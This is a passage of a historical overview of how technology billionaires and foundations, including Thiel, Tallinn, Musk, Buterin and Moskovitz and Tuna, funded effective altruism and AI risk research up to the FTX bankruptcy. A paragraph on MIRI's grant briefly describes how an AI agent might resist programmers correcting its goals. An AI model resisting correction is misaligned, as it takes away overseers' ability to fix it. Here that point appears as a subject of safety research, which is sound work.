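# Technology billionaires and venture investors as backers of effective altruism and AI risk research before the FTX collapse

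## Effective altruism, AI risk and their wealthy supporters before 2022

Effective altruism (EA), which took its name in 2011, is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. AI risk research, which most people now call AI safety or alignment, aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence and is about ten years older than EA. From around 2005, a few people with technology fortunes funded most of the early research on AI risk, and several of them also funded effective altruism. This period ended in November 2022 with the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's largest prospective donors.

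### From a drowning child to charity evaluation

Effective altruism descends from an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) started from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He added that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A weaker version of this principle, which was enough for his purpose, requires action only when the sacrifice is morally insignificant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy.

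Singer then argued that a child ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as one ten yards away, so long as relief workers can reach her, and that a person is not excused because others also do nothing. He held that a person can owe more than £5 even if £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough, because not everyone will give it and a larger gift will therefore prevent more suffering. On this view, giving to famine relief is a duty, and it is wrong to spend the money on fashionable clothes instead.

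A donor with a reason to give must still choose among charities. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, faced this problem with their own donations. In 2007 they founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those with the best evidence of achieving results at low cost, such as distributors of bed nets against malaria. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to get people to give more. It asks members to pledge at least a tenth of their income for life. According to a history on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million. In early 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

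The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff through a single charity and needed a name for it. In December 2011, seventeen people voted and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) dates the vote to the 3rd, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates it to the 5th. The term "effective altruism" caught on slowly. In his March 2012 blog post *A Name for a Movement?*, the software engineer Jeff Kaufman considered several names, including "optimal philanthropy", and leaned towards "smart giving". He noted the following February that the community had settled on "effective altruism".

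MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. He tentatively takes "good" to mean everyone's wellbeing, counted equally. The definition deliberately omits Singer's duty. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted it to include no requirement of sacrifice. A billionaire can therefore fund effective altruism, and even adopt the label, without accepting Singer's conclusion about luxuries.

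Earning to give, the idea that first drew press attention to effective altruism, means choosing a high-paid career in order to donate much of the income. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people typically donate 20 to 50 per cent of their salary and should choose a job they believe is at least harmless. MacAskill complained that casual observers mistook earning to give for the whole of effective altruism, when 80,000 Hours recommended it as a long-term path for only about 15 per cent of altruistic graduates with a wide choice of careers.

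### How AI risk joined the list of causes

Effective altruists say they are open in principle to working on any problem and choose only by how much good the work does, a position MacAskill calls cause-neutrality. They judged early on that work on global poverty met this standard, and two further ideas led some of them to conclude that work on AI risk did too.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction, as well as a civilisation that survives but can never regain its prospects. It excludes a world war from which humanity could recover, however terrible.

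The other is longtermism, the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". MacAskill coined the word in 2017 (Steele 2022, *Longtermism*). An introduction on the EA Forum bases the case for it on three premises: future people matter, there could be vastly more of them than people alive today, and present actions can predictably influence how their lives go.

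Together these ideas yield an argument from expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. With eight billion people alive, work that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and counting people not yet born can make the figure enormously larger. Knowing whether a particular research grant lowers the chance by one in a million, or at all, is much harder than counting a charity's bed nets, and sceptics focus their criticism on this difficulty. MacAskill conceded that no randomised trial can measure the probability of extinction over the next two centuries, but he defended relying on models and careful argument instead.

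A donation to AI risk research is weak evidence that the donor accepts longtermism. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe could come within a few decades has reason to fund prevention for the sake of people already living.

After effective altruism's 2015 global conference, the journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, wrote that a movement once mostly about poverty was becoming one for funding computer science research to avert an AI apocalypse. But poverty still ranked well ahead of AI in the 2017 community survey, which MacAskill cites. Extreme poverty was a top cause for 41 per cent of respondents, and AI for 16 per cent. Respondents selected themselves, and some must have named several top causes, because the survey's shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Individual donors also favoured global health that year, giving it 48 per cent of the roughly $2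 million they put into the movement's pooled Effective Altruism Funds, compared with 18 per cent for the long-term future fund.

In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk from October 2021, Todd showed that highly engaged members ranked AI and movement-building highest, while global health still received the largest share of the money. He thought this mismatch was partly sensible because a health charity can hire competent outsiders and spend large sums quickly, whereas AI alignment had few existing professionals to hire.

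### A field older than the movement

Research on AI risk began independently of effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's account, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky concluded that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Its official purpose changed more slowly. Until 2006, the mission on its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Early donors could therefore have been funding protection from AI, its development, or both.

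Bostrom came to the subject from philosophy. His 2002 paper lists ways humanity might come to a sudden end, ranked roughly by how likely he thought they were. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk*, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study such risks.

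A gift to the Singularity Institute in 2006 could not have been a gift to effective altruism, which did not yet exist under that name. After 2011 it is harder to separate support for AI risk research from support for effective altruism, because the two communities shared readers, staff and funders. They had shared some vocabulary even earlier. In January 2003 a contributor to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about the future of intelligence, used the phrase "effective altruism" in recommending work towards the singularity. By 2019 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had formally endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism, MacAskill reports. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had endorsed it only in a personal capacity. Effective altruists also gave large sums to the older field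 of AI risk research. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists over $14.7 million to MIRI from Open Philanthropy alone by July 2022.

Effective altruism and AI risk research still shared only some of their donors. People could fund AI research because they feared AI without having any interest in bed nets, or fund bed nets while regarding superintelligence as science fiction.

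### The people and the forms their support took

Nine people recur throughout this history. Seven had a fortune to give or a direct say in how one was spent, and the other two, MacAskill and Karnofsky, strongly influenced where such money went.

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, give through their foundation, Good Ventures.
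- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, paid for FLI's 2015 programme of AI research grants.
- Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, was an early patron of the Singularity Institute.
- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype.
- Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made large gifts in cryptocurrency.
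- Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then FTX, with the stated aim of earning to give.
- William MacAskill became the movement's best-known spokesman after Singer.
- Holden Karnofsky went from GiveWell to running Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

How much their support reveals about their beliefs depends on its form. A personal gift brings no financial return, so it is fair evidence that the donor thought the recipient worth the sum, but it seldom shows why. One donor may have fully accepted the longtermist argument, while another who gave the same amount may simply have liked the founder. The sum also has to be judged against the donor's wealth, since $1 million is only 0.01% of $10 billion. Some gifts cannot be publicly traced to a donor at all. According to the Stanford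 Social Innovation Review, outsiders cannot link a grant from a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor holds at a sponsoring charity, to the original donor.

A foundation with staff usually publishes more, but it is less clear whose opinions it is publishing. Open Philanthropy's staff published long explanations of their decisions, which are good evidence of what Karnofsky and his colleagues thought but indirect evidence of what Moskovitz thought. The inference is much safer for Tuna, because she helped choose the causes herself and answered "Yes" when the magazine's interviewer asked whether she identified as an effective altruist.

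Shares in an AI company may make an investor richer whether or not the company makes AI any safer, so owning them does not show whether the investor was motivated by concern about AI risk or by financial ambition. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as what the investor wrote at the time or commercial terms that a pure profit-seeker would have refused. Motive is harder still to infer for venture firms, because their partners invest mainly the money of limited partners, the institutions and individuals to whom they owe a return. A venture firm's stake in FTX is evidence that its partners expected the company to grow, but very poor evidence that they cared where Bankman-Fried's profits would go.

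Public praise is the cheapest form of support. Musk endorsed MacAskill's book on longtermism in August 2022, which didn't commit him to giving any money. Still, praise can show more clearly than a donation which claim a backer agrees with and how far. It can also be self-interested, as when a venture firm promotes its own investment by advertising the altruism of a founder whose company it holds shares in.

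### Timeline, 2000 to November 2022

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell |
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can |
| 2010 | Moskovitz and Tuna sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth |
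| 2011 | Good Ventures makes its first grant, to GiveWell; in December, 17 people vote for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" |
| 2012 | MacAskill meets Bankman-Fried at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million to FLI for AI research |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell; MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism"; Bankman-Fried founds Alameda Research |
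| 2019 | Bankman-Fried and colleagues open FTX |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic, an AI company with a stated focus on safety |
| February 2022 | The FTX Foundation opens its Future Fund for longtermist projects |
| August 2022 | MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future*, with Musk's public endorsement |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |

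## Early gifts to AI risk research from Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and cryptocurrency founders

### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

In the winter of 2005–06 Peter Thiel offered to match donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, in a drive that ran from 20 December to 19 February, according to Timelines Wiki. He also joined the institute's advisory board. In May 2006 he took part in the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The institute held this conference on smarter-than-human intelligence every year until 2012.

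In May 2007 the institute announced a larger drive. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) called it a $400,000 challenge "backed by" Thiel. He put up half of that, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, and the institute's announcement, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, thanked its "matching fund donors" in the plural. In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an evening for eight unconventional nonprofits and promised to match each guest's gift to each group, up to $1,000. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* put the attendance at roughly 200, so the Singularity Institute could have received at most about $200,000 from him through this offer.

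MIRI, as the institute is now called, credits the Thiel Foundation with giving $1,627,000 in total. The three drives account for at most about $500,000 of this, so most of Thiel's money must have come in other gifts.

Thiel explained his reasons to the science writer Ronald Bailey in September 2007, between sessions of the second Summit. In the interview, published in Reason as *'Technology Is at the Center'*, he described the institute as "a group of really smart people working on an important problem". He said he gave to causes that would benefit all of humanity but that no company would pay for, because the benefits were too diffuse or lay 20 to 40 years away. He thought governments and universities also neglected such causes, often because the causes were too unconventional. Research on extending human life met the same test, and in 2006 he had pledged $3.5 million in matching funds to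 the Methuselah Foundation for anti-ageing research, more than twice what he gave MIRI in total.

This explanation had little to do with danger. Bailey asked about Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued that humanity should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous. Thiel agreed that the technologies were dangerous, but he thought that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and he wanted free countries to "just hit the accelerator really hard". He came closest to the institute's concern when he conceded that "making sure the technology arc is positive rather than negative" was not a bad thing.

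This was a reasonable reading of the institute when Thiel began donating, because its official purpose was still to create a Friendly AI. By 2007 the institute said it existed to confront both "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI, and Bailey described its chief goal as ensuring that such machines would be friendly to humans. Thiel could still support it without choosing between speed and safety, because its staff hoped to achieve both. His gifts are good evidence that he thought superhuman AI was important and neglected, but weak evidence that he feared it.

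Thiel kept some contact with the people around the institute for a few years. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post with a partial transcript of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, notes that Thiel spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. By the time he talked to Rogan, in August 2024, he was hostile. "I don't like the Effective Altruist people," he said, though he conceded that they were winning the argument over AI. On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he compared effective altruists and the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area to Calvinists. This hostility was consistent with his earlier views, since he already wanted faster progress in 2007 and in 2024 he objected to the call for global regulation to restrain it.

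### What MIRI's list of contributors can show

MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and want recognition for it. Some of the totals in the version last updated on 30 April 2026 include gifts made after FTX collapsed. The version dated 13 November 2021, almost exactly a year before the bankruptcy, is a better guide to the early donors.

| Contributor | Total at 13 November 2021 | Total at 30 April 2026 | Increase |
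|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 | $1,167,093 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 | none |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 | none |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 | $546,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 | $773,137 | none |
| Alameda Research | $113,226 | $132,226 | $19,000 |

By late 2021, the four individual donors in the table had given MIRI about $8.9 million, roughly three-fifths of what Open Philanthropy had given. (McCaleb developed the Ripple and Stellar payment systems.) The 2026 list shows Tallinn slightly ahead of Thiel, but in November 2021 Tallinn was still more than $540,000 behind. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI 130 times as much as Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

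In 2021, MIRI classed a donor as "recent" if at least $500 of their support had come in 2015 or later, and as "past" otherwise. It listed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, so practically all of the foundation's $1,627,000 arrived before 2015.

The same rule makes Alameda's extra $19,000 puzzling. The 2026 version counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 in the previous five years, and MIRI lists Alameda as a past donor. If MIRI applied the rule strictly, Alameda gave less than $500 after April 2021, and the $19,000 is older support that MIRI credited late. Alternatively, someone at MIRI may have moved Alameda to the list of past donors by hand after it went bankrupt.

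MIRI's totals for recent contributors also include "matching funds leveraged", which presumably means money that someone else added because of the contributor's gift. If one donor gives $100 and a second donor matches it, MIRI may credit the first with $200 and the second with $100, although it received only $200. The $8.9 million could therefore include money that the four did not give. MIRI states this policy only for recent contributors, so it is unclear whether Thiel's total includes matched money.

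Money that passed through another organisation appears under that organisation's name. The 2021 list shows $250,252 from FLI and does not include Musk, although his pledge had paid for most of the FLI programme that gave MIRI a $250,000 grant.

MIRI's contributor list omits people who do not want recognition, and one of them may be its largest donor. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes the donors who have given at least $500,000, without stating the sums. It begins with an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021, followed by Open Philanthropy and then Buterin. All the donors who also appear on the contributor list are in descending order of their totals there. If the anonymous investor is also ranked by total, this person gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million, and far more than Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb combined. Two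 other anonymous Ethereum investors, who gave in 2017 and 2026, appear further down. Any account of what technology donors believed about AI has to leave out these anonymous investors, though they may have supplied a large part of MIRI's money.

### Tallinn's wider giving and the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

Jaan Tallinn's total donations to MIRI understate his role because he gave to several organisations and helped start two of them, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. He alone paid for FLI's first major conference, and he was still one of its donors in 2018. He also provides much of the money distributed by a grantmaker called the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's 2026 list credits that fund with $3,372,000. The 2021 list omits it, although the fund made MIRI a substantial grant in 2019, according to Timelines Wiki.

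Tallinn explained his interest in AI by comparing its development to a rocket launch, and FLI used the comparison in its 2015 publicity. He said engineers first try to get the most acceleration, but once the rocket picks up speed they also have to steer. Thiel had talked in 2007 about accelerating AI, while Tallinn was paying for work on steering it. Both also backed its acceleration by buying shares in the AI company DeepMind.

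Cryptocurrency brought in a new group of donors. When coin prices rose steeply in 2017 and 2021, early holders could suddenly give away millions of dollars. Timelines Wiki records surges of such gifts to MIRI in both years, with Buterin among the donors each time. McCaleb must also have given some of his money between the end of April and the middle of November 2021, because MIRI's 2026 list counts him as a recent donor but his total did not change after that November.

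In 2021 Buterin also gave FLI Shiba Inu coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the market price, many times more than all the other gifts to AI risk research described here. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him the coins without being asked.

The market price can greatly overstate what a gift like this is worth. The headline value is the number of coins multiplied by the latest trading price, which may reflect sales of only a few coins. Suppose a charity receives a million coins priced at $1 each. If buyers want only 100,000 at that price and the rest sell for an average of 40 cents, the charity receives $460,000, not $1 million. The gap is small for a coin with many buyers, such as Ethereum's ether, but can be very large for a joke coin when one holder owns a big share of the supply.

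MIRI's figure for Buterin is therefore more reliable than the headline value of his gift to FLI. It stayed at exactly $5,411,216 from 2021 to 2026 while cryptocurrency prices rose and fell, so MIRI evidently fixed a dollar value when it received or sold the coins. FLI could spend only what it got from selling its coins, and any proceeds it had not spent by November 2022 had not yet paid for research. The gift to FLI is also weaker evidence of commitment than its size suggests, because Buterin had neither bought nor asked for the coins. Still, he could have kept the proceeds, and he chose to give coins to an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk.

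### Musk's $10 million pledge

Musk's pledge to FLI in January 2015 was larger than the combined amount Thiel, Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb had given MIRI by 2021. It is also easier to trace, because FLI published the recipient and size of each grant.

The pledge came out of a three-day conference in Puerto Rico at the start of that month, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended and Tallinn covered the cost. The attendees produced a document on research priorities and an open letter calling for work to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,600 people eventually signed the letter, including heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind.

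Musk had attended the conference and was already an adviser to CSER, which helped organise it. On 15 January FLI announced that he would give $10 million for a worldwide research programme. CSER (2015) added that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

Musk gave his reason in one sentence of the announcement, which *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced. He said that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. He did not mention future generations or effective altruism. *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post inviting effective altruists to apply, stated that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had partly motivated him. That would connect the gift to the ideas behind longtermism, but the explanation came from the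 post and not from Musk.

FLI offered $6 million in the first round and kept the other $4 million for later. Applicants had until 1 March to send a proposal of 300 to 1,000 words. Those who passed the first review had until 17 May to submit a full proposal, and FLI planned to announce the winners around 1 July and start paying them in September. Most of the money was for projects of up to three years that cost between $100,000 and $500,000. FLI excluded research that only made AI more capable. It wanted work such as making machine-learning systems easier to interpret or making sure that autonomous systems "fail gracefully". It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, but work on near-term problems qualified if solving them was an important first step.

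Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and about one in eight succeeded. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July FLI named 37 winning teams, to which it planned to give about $7 million. Until then the field had consisted largely of a few small institutes, so the applications revealed a previously unknown level of demand, though some applicants may simply have relabelled existing work.

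The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre run jointly by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and CSER at Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) put the grant at £1 million. The university expected it to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

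The winners of this grant had close ties to the people who awarded it. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, Musk advised CSER, and CSER had helped run the conference that led to the programme. The university said the applications had gone through "a thorough academic review process", and hardly anyone else worked on this kind of AI policy in 2015. Still, more than a fifth of the money in the first open competition for AI safety research went to institutes that its organisers and main donor already knew well.

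### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy joined Musk in funding the 2015 round. It had named risks from AI as a priority in March of that year, and its staff followed the competition closely from the start. Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. Around May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. After attending the final panel meeting in late June, Open Philanthropy's representatives settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

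The shortage arose partly because FLI had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. This would use all the money if every project lasted three years and cost the same each year. But if, for example, a quarter of the first year's $2 million went to one-year projects, $500,000 would be left over in each of the next two years, and FLI could not use it for more projects in the first year. It would then have allocated only $5 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's grant came without this restriction and could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel also helped to spread the budgets of some projects over a longer period so that they could use Musk's money.

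Open Philanthropy wanted to influence the competition as well as increase the number of winners. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that a major reason for considering the grant was the hope that FLI would let Open Philanthropy's staff take part in the process. FLI did, and Amodei joined the review panel. He argued for 11 first-round proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have failed. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Musk gave several times as much money, but nothing suggests that he took part in choosing the projects.

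It is less certain how many projects were funded only because of the extra money. About eight of the 37 were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its staff thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving the other projects less. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The published account of the grant lists an unusual number of doubts for a document that the recipient reviewed beforehand. The main one was that the research might prove useless, a risk the staff considered inherent in such a young field. They also worried that more attention to AI risk could lead to counterproductive regulation, but on balance they expected work of this kind to make that less likely.

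Other complaints concerned FLI itself. FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on which proposals to fund, which gave FLI a reason to make the applications sound better than they were. Before the second round, FLI passed on an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read them, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had led them to expect. They also considered it risky to rely on an organisation run entirely by volunteers.

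The competition's design may have put off some good researchers. Some applicants were unsure what research qualified. FLI told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the original call had advertised grants of $100,000 to $500,000. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the low budgets had helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions. It thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that has since come to dominate AI.

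Open Philanthropy also had conflicts of interest, as funders and applicants belonged to a small circle. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that one applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. MIRI had also submitted two, and its former executive director by then worked for GiveWell.

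### What the grants paid for

Much of the research addressed the problem that people cannot write down everything they want an AI system to do or avoid. Three of the 2015 projects tried to have machines learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. Stuart Russell at Berkeley received $342,727 for work on aligning AI with human values, the largest of the ordinary project grants, and Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212.

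Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000 for a different approach to the same difficulty. A machine is safer if a person has to approve its every decision, but it is also slow and expensive to run. Christiano proposed to study systems that act as their human operator would have wanted if consulted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, such a system could be fast without pursuing goals of its own, but it could do harm if it mispredicted the operator's wishes.

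MIRI's $250,000 went towards simple mathematical models of advanced AI. One of these concerned a "corrigible" agent, which does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. An agent pursuing a goal could resist without malice, because it will usually achieve less of its original goal if someone changes it.

Other grants had much more immediate uses. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University received $200,000 to help AI systems recognise situations that their designers had not anticipated. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon received the same amount for systems that explain their decisions to people. Grants also funded work on autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and threats to the financial system. Someone who thought human extinction was a far-fetched worry could have supported many of these projects, so the list of winners is weak evidence of whether Musk accepted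 the longtermist case.

Some of the money went to effective altruists. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Centre for Effective Altruism received $119,670 to model which kinds of AI safety work should come first. In their 2017 review, Open Philanthropy's staff counted eight grants to people or organisations in the movement and thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. They were more enthusiastic about 13 other projects, four because they seemed particularly likely to help the field grow and nine because they seemed promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition. The staff said they had not studied any of these projects in depth.

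By April 2017 the recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures measure activity rather than any improvement in AI safety. The staff had also become more worried that some academics were describing their existing research as safety work to get money. Lempel believed the grant had been worth its cost, but was less sure it had been worth the time he spent on it.

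### How much of the pledge can be traced

FLI ran a second competition in 2018, with another $2 million from Musk, for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. According to FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million and ten received grants. The two largest, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale for research on the governance of AI and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a very general AI. Both competitions drew on the original $10 million pledge, as Conn (2018) confirmed in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*.

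Adding up the individual grants gives an estimate of how much of that pledge reached researchers.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 32 research projects, 2015 | $4,756,023 |
| Oxford–Cambridge centre, 2015 | $1,500,000 |
| Four conference and education grants, 2015 | $448,807 |
| All 37 grants, 2015 | $6,704,830 |
| Open Philanthropy's contribution | −$1,186,000 |
| Musk's share in 2015 | $5,518,830 |
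| Ten grants, 2018 | $2,000,036 |
| Musk's share of both rounds | $7,518,866 |

The lists of grants therefore account for about three-quarters of the pledge. Musk's share of the first round comes to almost $500,000 less than the $6 million available, as one would expect if the rule of $2 million a year kept FLI from using the whole amount.

The estimate is uncertain because FLI has published different totals for its 2015 awards. Its report for that year gives $7.1 million, its current website gives $6.5 million, and the listed grants add up to a figure between the two. Depending on which is right, Musk's share of both rounds was between $7.3 million and $7.9 million. These totals are for grants that FLI recommended, and it may not have paid all of them. It spent only $2.9 million in 2015, mostly on first instalments, and later instalments depended on the projects' success.

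That leaves between $2.1 million and $2.7 million of the $10 million unaccounted for. FLI may have spent some of it on reviewing applications or conferences, or Musk may never have paid the full amount. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the money for the 2015 grants passed through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It is safest to say that Musk pledged $10 million and that about $7.5 million of it went into grants that FLI announced by name.

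## How Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation funded AI risk work

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna funded a permanent research staff, whereas Musk pledged a fixed sum and left volunteers at FLI to run the competition for it. The staff spent years choosing causes before spending much on AI. Between 2016 and 2021, they directed more than $130 million to just three institutions working on AI.

### From the Giving Pledge to Open Philanthropy

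Moskovitz was 26 and Tuna 25 when they became the youngest billionaires to sign the Giving Pledge in 2010. He had left Facebook two years earlier and was running Asana, a software company, so she gave up her job at the *Wall Street Journal* to work out what to do with the money. Forbes estimated their fortune at more than $9 billion in 2015, according to O'Neil's *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (2015). It grew to about $14.3 billion by the end of 2017, according to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, and the couple intended to give nearly all of it away before they died.

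Tuna visited most of the big foundations for advice. Some told her to think about the causes that touched her heart, but this didn't help her, because she had no particular cause in mind and wanted to do as much good as possible. She found more help in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), in which Singer argues that rich people should give effectively as well as generously, and features GiveWell's work. A friend then introduced her to Karnofsky. Over brunch they talked about adding iodine to salt, a cheap way to protect children's mental development, and she began to wonder how many other promising causes donors had overlooked because they were dull.

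In 2011 Tuna joined GiveWell's board, and Good Ventures gave $50,000 to GiveWell and $1.1 million to charities it recommended. The largest of these grants paid for bed nets and deworming. GiveWell moved its staff of five from New York to San Francisco in 2012, partly to be closer to Tuna. By then it had started GiveWell Labs, a joint project with Good Ventures to look beyond charities that deliver aid directly. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy.

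Good Ventures has no staff of its own. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures or a related fund paid for them. Explaining the arrangement in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy (PACS), Tuna said she and Moskovitz had wanted other donors to be able to use the research too.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

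Open Philanthropy chose its causes before it chose whom to fund. Tuna, Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who had joined GiveWell straight from Stanford, made long lists of problems and ranked them by three criteria:

- **Importance:** how many individuals the problem affects, and how deeply.
- **Neglectedness:** how little attention it receives from others, particularly other major philanthropists.
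- **Tractability:** whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress.

Neglectedness matters because the first funder in a field can usually pick the best projects, while later funders have to choose from what earlier ones passed over. But donors may also neglect a problem because nobody can make progress on it, which is why Tuna says the criteria have to be considered together.

Karnofsky told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that climate change was "obviously highly important", but he thought other problems of similar importance were more neglected and more tractable. Farm animal welfare did well on these criteria because the whole animal protection movement had been spending at most $25 million a year on billions of farm animals.

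People could apply the same criteria and rank causes differently, since there is no common scale for comparing a hen's suffering with the risk of a pandemic. Tuna told O'Neil that "we don't think there is an objectively best cause". The staff also expected many of their grants to fail, but a few very large successes could justify the failures. Karnofsky called this approach "hits-based giving".

### Why AI risk passed the test

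Karnofsky wrote on Open Philanthropy's blog in September 2016 that he had once seen AI risk as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community".

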